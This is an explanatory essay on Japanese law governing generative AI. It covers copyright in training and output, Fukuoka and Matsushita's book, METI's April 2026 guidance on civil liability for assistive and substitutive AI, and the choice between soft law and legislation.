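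People who generate something at home and only view or download it can rely on the private use exception, but they lose that exception if they post the result online. The subcommittee suggests that a different exception, Article 30-3, may cover companies' internal drafts while they consider whether to use a work. Fukuoka also recommends a trade mark search before a company puts an AI image on its products, because an image that infringes no copyright may still resemble a registered mark.

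The user is normally responsible for infringing output. According to the subcommittee, the developer or service provider may also be responsible if the system often produces infringing copies, or if the company knew this was likely and did nothing to prevent it. Effective safeguards reduce the company's risk of being held responsible, even when a user deliberately tries to get a copy.

### Who owns copyright in the output

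Fukuoka reports the prevailing view that copyright arises in AI output only if a human had a creative intention and made a creative contribution. A simple instruction is usually not enough. If no copyright arises, nobody owns the output and anyone may use it, even if the provider's terms give the user all rights in it. Fukuoka thinks copyright may arise if the user had a particular picture or text in mind and spent time and effort on the prompts to achieve it.

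The subcommittee gives less weight to effort. A detailed prompt helps a user's claim to copyright if it specifies creative expression, but a long prompt that contains only ideas does not. Generating hundreds of pictures and choosing the best one doesn't normally help either. A user who revises the prompt in response to each result has a better claim. If a person then retouches the picture creatively, copyright covers only the retouched parts.

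Yoshiyuki Tamura (2025) writes in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* that he knew of no reported Japanese case on copyright in AI output as of June that year. The closest comparison he offers is a 1984 judgment about long-tailed chickens, in which the Kochi District Court remarked that a breeder who produced beautiful tails through crossbreeding and special care had not created a copyrighted work. Many people who write prompts are arguably in a similar position, since they work hard for a result whose details they don't determine.

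In November 2025 police in Chiba Prefecture treated an AI-generated image as protected by copyright when they referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of using another person's image on a book cover without permission. The creator had reportedly entered more than 20,000 prompts. Under the subcommittee's criteria, that number would matter less than whether the creator was refining specific details along the way.

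Fukuoka advises creators to record how they make a work so that they can prove their intention and contribution later. A useful record would probably include the prompts in order, the intermediate results, the reasons for each change and any edits by hand. The subcommittee warns that creators who license unprotected output as if they owned the copyright could be committing a breach of contract or even fraud. Someone who copies unprotected output may still be liable in tort if they do it in a way that harms another company's business interests.

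### The two editions of the generative AI book

Fukuoka and Matsushita wrote both editions of *生成AIの法的リスクと対策*, one published before the subcommittee's document and the other after it. The first edition, published in October 2023, has 303 pages. Its opening chapter explains how generative AI works, describes regulation in Japan and abroad, and outlines the legal risks. The publisher described the book as an accessible guide for business people to copyright, personal data, portrait rights and trade secrets.

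The revised edition of December 2025 separates training from use, as the subcommittee did, instead of following the newsletter's four stages, but this may be only a convenient way to arrange chapters. The chapter titles and the publisher's description do not show whether Fukuoka still thinks prompts usually fall outside information analysis, or which theory of reliance he now prefers.

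## Liability for harm and the choice between guidelines and legislation

When a company's AI injures someone, the victim often has no contract with the company and almost never has one with the developer. Without a contract, disclaimers and liability caps don't limit what the victim can recover, and the claim has to rest on general law. In Japan, the two main grounds are tort liability under Article 709 of the Civil Code and product liability under the Product Liability Act.

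### Tort and product liability

To win a tort claim, the victim must show that the defendant was negligent and that this negligence infringed a protected interest, such as health or property, and caused damage. Negligence means failing to prevent harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Courts set the required level of care based on how dangerous the activity is, how serious the harm would be, and what they can expect of an ordinary person in the defendant's job. This test suits cases where the court can examine a person's decision, so it is awkward to apply when an AI system acted and nobody checked.

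Under Japan's Product Liability Act, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, meaning one less safe than it should ordinarily be, however careful the manufacturer was. But the Act covers only manufactured or processed movable things, which excludes software alone, including an AI program that a company sells as a service. If a manufacturer builds the same program into a robot, the robot is a product, and a fault in the program can make it defective. The European Union's revised directive, in force since December 2024, treats software itself as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law.

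METI considers a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. A bug disables the robot's protective stop, and it hits a worker who has walked in front of it. METI thinks this is probably a design defect, since the maker could have supplied a version without the bug and the warehouse operator could hardly have guarded against it. If the operator let the robot's sensors get dirty, against the maker's instructions, the maker is probably not liable, provided that the robot detects weak sensors and warns about them.

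Liability for updates is harder to determine, because the Act judges defects as of the time of delivery. According to METI's minutes from December 2025, members of the study group behind this work disagreed about how to treat accidents caused by updates. One view was that a maker who keeps control of a product through updates hasn't finished delivering it, so a court could judge the product as of the update. The opposing view was that the cause must already have been present when the customer received the product.

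In his University of Tokyo talk of February 2024, Fukuoka listed eight legal risks of generative AI, including acting on false information, discriminating because of bias in the output, and breaking the laws that reserve certain work for lawyers or doctors. He does not say in the slides who is liable for these harms. In his copyright newsletter he takes a position on damages, but only for infringement.

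### METI's guidance of April 2026

METI published its guidance on civil liability on 9 April 2026, according to a bilingual newsletter published that June by the lawyers Nobuto Shirane and Tatsushi Yasuda (2026). METI names the study group's ten members. Six were law professors, and Fukuoka was one of two practising lawyers. The group met four times between August 2025 and January 2026, according to a report by Mizuho Research & Technologies, the contractor that ran the meetings, *令和7年度技術開発調査等推進事業（AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する調査研究及び研究会運営）調査報告書* (2026). The minutes do not name speakers, so none of the opinions below can be attributed to Fukuoka.

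The aim was to apply existing law to AI without changing it. There were hardly any court decisions, and METI had heard that companies were hesitating to build or adopt AI because they couldn't tell who would be liable. According to the minutes from August 2025, a member at the first meeting objected even to calling the result 準則 ("rules"), since the group meant to leave concepts such as negligence and causation unchanged. METI settled on 手引き ("guide"). The guide mainly covers harm to third parties and leaves out some common arrangements, such as the use of open-source AI.

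METI's main distinction is between assistive AI, which supports a human decision, and substitutive AI, whose output people rely on in place of one. METI considers most current AI assistive. Using assistive AI neither raises nor lowers the care the user owes. A lawyer who cites a precedent that an AI system made up is judged like any other lawyer who failed to check a precedent. The developer is rarely liable to third parties if it explained the system's limits, because the user is expected to catch mistakes. METI relies here on a 2018 Fukushima District Court judgment about a driver who followed a navigation system down a narrow road and scratched the car on overhanging trees. The court held that the driver should have judged the road for himself.

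Substitutive AI has to meet two conditions. There must be a need to leave people out, for example because they couldn't handle the volume or work through the night. The system must also be accurate and safe enough, which normally means at least as good as an ordinary person doing the same work. People can compensate for the model's weaknesses, so METI assesses the whole process, not only the model.

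If both conditions hold, the user's duty is to set up a sound process around the AI and run it properly, rather than to judge each case with care. METI takes this from two Supreme Court decisions, of 1993 and 2003, on cash machines that paid out to someone using another person's card or passbook. No bank clerk had looked at those withdrawals, and the court asked whether the bank had designed and managed the whole system to keep out unauthorised users as far as possible.

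METI classifies seven invented cases:

| AI system | Type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery route planner | Assistive | It doesn't see the road, so the driver must judge whether a route is safe |
| Legal research tool | Assistive | The Attorney Act restricts legal work to lawyers |
| Image generator | Assistive | A picture may look like a celebrity, so someone must check it before use |
| Tenant screening | Assistive | Biased scores could lead to unlawful refusals |
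| X-ray inspection of bags | Probably substitutive | It is fast and at least as accurate as a human inspector |
| Warehouse robot | Possibly substitutive | It is safe enough within limits that the warehouse sets |
| Customer service agent | Either | It depends on how accurate the answers are and when staff step in |

Tenant screening fits least well. A landlord can't tell from a single score whether the model is biased, so METI focuses on what the landlord found out about the model beforehand. This is close to the duty for substitutive AI, and a member called the case a grey area, according to the January 2026 minutes.

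### The inspection case

A bag maker sends its bags to an inspection company, which X-rays them. AI from an outside developer examines the images first and passes the uncertain ones to human reviewers. This is more accurate than human inspection alone and takes about half the time. On a rare occasion, the AI misses the tip of a cutter blade, which injures a customer.

The bag maker is liable whether or not it was careful, because a bag with a blade in it has a manufacturing defect. The customer would probably sue the bag maker first. The liability of the other two companies matters if the bag maker can't pay or wants to pass on the loss.

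For the inspection company, a court would first ask whether the AI was good enough to replace human judgement. METI takes its benchmark from a 2014 Tokyo District Court case about a company hired to find metal in bags. That company only had to find most of the objects that a person of average attentiveness would normally discover in such work. METI thinks a highly accurate system would exceed this standard.

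The court would then look at whether the company sent the right images to experienced human reviewers, checked whether the model was getting worse, and retrained it on objects it had missed. If so, the company isn't negligent merely because one blade got through. It has no duty to recheck every image, because that would defeat the purpose of using AI.

The developer must reduce missed objects as far as it reasonably can and explain where people need to step in. These duties are stricter than those for assistive AI, because an error can reach the customer without anyone seeing it. METI would again compare the system with an ordinary human inspector and would also consider what the developer promised the inspection company. A developer that meets both standards is unlikely to be liable to the customer.

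The customer's biggest problem is having to prove negligence when the companies hold the test results and logs. A court can order the companies to produce documents, but they may object that these contain trade secrets. The court then weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. In some medical cases, courts have presumed negligence, for instance when a doctor ignored the instructions supplied with a drug. METI thinks similar presumptions may suit some AI cases, but only as exceptions.

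Proving negligence may not be enough to establish liability. METI imagines an inspection company that should have used a model that finds 90% of objects but used one that finds 70%. Suppose the better model would have found everything the worse one did. Out of 100 objects, the worse model would miss 30, and the better one would catch 20 of those, so the chance that it would have caught the blade that caused the injury is two in three. Japanese courts require a "high probability" of causation, and two in three may well fall short, so the customer could lose even though the company was negligent and probably caused the injury.

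One answer is to award damages in proportion to the probability, which here would be two thirds of the loss. Some courts did this for people who may have had Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. In a 1994 judgment, the Osaka District Court used probabilities from 15% to 40%. METI expects few AI cases to qualify, partly because the probabilities are hard to estimate reliably.

### Is it negligent to trust an accurate AI?

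The study group argued about liability from its first meeting, where one member wanted a lighter duty for people who use highly accurate AI. The member said users should be able to trust such AI unless it is obviously wrong, because otherwise companies would be slow to adopt it. Another speaker replied that many civil law scholars think professionals such as lawyers must still make the final decision.

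The argument for trust became more detailed at the second meeting, according to METI's *第2回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025). A member cited research showing that people pay less attention when they work with a very accurate system, and the minutes also record a comment that training doesn't prevent this. Users would therefore struggle to comply with a rule that required them to catch rare mistakes. Distrust can also be harmful. The minutes mention a case abroad in which a doctor reportedly rejected a correct AI diagnosis, the patient's treatment was delayed, and the dispute went to court.

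Other members accepted much of this but argued that the duty doesn't become lighter and instead changes from checking each bag to making sure that the inspection system works. The chair found wide support for this position, and METI adopted it. It seems a sensible compromise for inspection work. It helps professionals less, since METI mostly treats their tools as assistive, however accurate they are. METI only notes the suggestion that a professional's duty might one day mainly be to know how to use AI well.

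Some members wanted users to bear more of the risk. One argued in December that a company which adopts the result of a black box should be responsible for whatever happened inside it, but left open whether this would need new legislation. At the last meeting, the group discussed a customer service agent that wrongly tells a buyer that a product qualifies for a public subsidy. One member thought the seller might be liable even if it had taken every possible care. This is close to liability without negligence, and METI did not go that far, so a buyer misled by a well-run agent may have to bear the loss.

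METI's approach has a practical weakness, because a company must decide in advance whether its AI is substitutive, while a court decides after an accident. METI admits that there is no clear standard of accuracy yet. If a company stops checking individual results, a court may later find that its system was assistive and that the company should have kept checking. The standard may also rise. METI expects that once better systems are in general use, courts will compare a company's AI with those systems instead of with a human worker.

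### Rules inside the company

A company needs to have a process in place before it has to defend that process in court. In the 2024 talk, Fukuoka divided internal rules into written guidelines, approval procedures and staff training, which work alongside legal compliance and contracts.

For the written part, he used the Japan Deep Learning Association's template. It lets a company list the purposes for which staff may not use generative AI, then warns them about six kinds of input:

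- works in which someone else holds the copyright
- registered trade marks and designs
- photographs and names of famous people
- personal information
- secrets that another company disclosed in confidence
- the organisation's own secrets

The template warns that AI-generated text may be false, may infringe someone's rights, may not be protected by copyright, and may not be open to commercial use. It also tells staff to follow the provider's restrictions. These rules suit assistive AI, where a person can check the result. A company that lets AI inspect bags or answer customers on its own also needs rules on who monitors accuracy and when a person takes over.

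It is often unclear how the law applies to a new use of AI. In such cases, Fukuoka recommends effort in proportion to risk, and he reminds companies that legal risk is only one of the risks they face. A company might let staff draft internal memos with a chatbot after a short training session, but require approval and regular testing for AI that screens job applicants. This advice is sound where the law is uncertain, but it does not justify ignoring a clear prohibition because the fine is small.

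### Guidelines that courts may use

Fukuoka placed co-regulation between direct regulation, in which the state sets and enforces the rules, and self-regulation, in which companies set their own. The AI Guidelines for Business are closest to self-regulation, although the government writes them. The guidelines set out shared principles such as safety, fairness and transparency. Companies are to analyse their risks, design a system to manage them, and keep revising it as problems appear.

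It was unclear whether following these guidelines would help a company in court, and Mizuho Research & Technologies gives this as one reason for the liability project. METI answers that compliance doesn't decide whether a company was negligent. But it can still help a company avoid liability. If a company investigated its risks as the guidelines recommend and an unusual accident happened anyway, a court is more likely to find that the company couldn't have foreseen it. Reasonable precautions also make it less likely that the company failed to prevent harm.

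The copyright scholars' objection to the official draft on AI and copyright, which Fukuoka quoted in the talk, is therefore relevant here too. They accepted the draft only as "a first draft of a legal interpretation" (一つの法解釈のたたき台), a phrase they took from METI's rules on electronic commerce. METI uses almost the same words for its liability guidance and repeats that courts may disagree. But because there are so few judgments to cite, lawyers and insurers will probably rely heavily on the guidance.

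Fukuoka's suggestion that no single tool can settle everything also holds for liability. Contracts can divide the loss between the inspection company and the developer, but they don't bind the injured customer. Tort law gives the customer a claim but little access to the evidence. Internal rules may prevent the accident, but they don't compensate anyone if it happens.

### The AI Promotion Act and the case for more

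The Cabinet Office's AI Institutional Study Group, on which Fukuoka sat, published its interim report jointly with the government's AI Strategy Council on 4 February 2025. According to METI's summary of the policy, Japan would combine existing law with soft law and consider new regulation only where it couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily. The AI Promotion Act, which followed in May and was based on the report, gives the government a coordinating role but adds no rules on compensation, so METI had to work from the Civil Code. Fukuoka joined the Cabinet Office's Expert Panel on AI Strategy that October.

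The minutes of METI's liability group contain arguments for restraint and for going further. Several members worried about discouraging innovation. One thought that holding makers liable for every rare error would deter the development even of systems that are safer overall. Another warned against imposing the same measures on every use of AI, because the risks differ so much.

The arguments for binding rules concern problems that are hard to solve through lawsuits. If many landlords use one developer's screening system, a person it scores unfairly may be turned away almost everywhere. That person would find it hard to sue the developer, so a member called for solutions that include public regulation. Another member pointed out that a company may choose to lose or settle a case rather than reveal its evidence. The victim gets paid, but nobody else learns what went wrong. The member suggested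 that regulators should be able to collect such information, and METI included the point in its guidance.

This second argument is probably the best reason for requiring major developers to report problems, since a fault in a widely used model can affect many companies at once. The requirement could be a form of co-regulation, in which developers choose their own safety measures but must report serious failures. It would also fit the 2025 policy, because companies have little reason to volunteer evidence that could be used against them. California went further than Japan in September 2025 by passing a law on transparency in frontier AI.

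In 2026 the Japanese government has continued to add soft law. It issued version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March and the liability guidance on 9 April, and the non-binding code on generative AI and intellectual property followed in August. METI still expects later guidance to specify what companies should do about AI agents, which can use outside tools and act on the results before anyone checks them.
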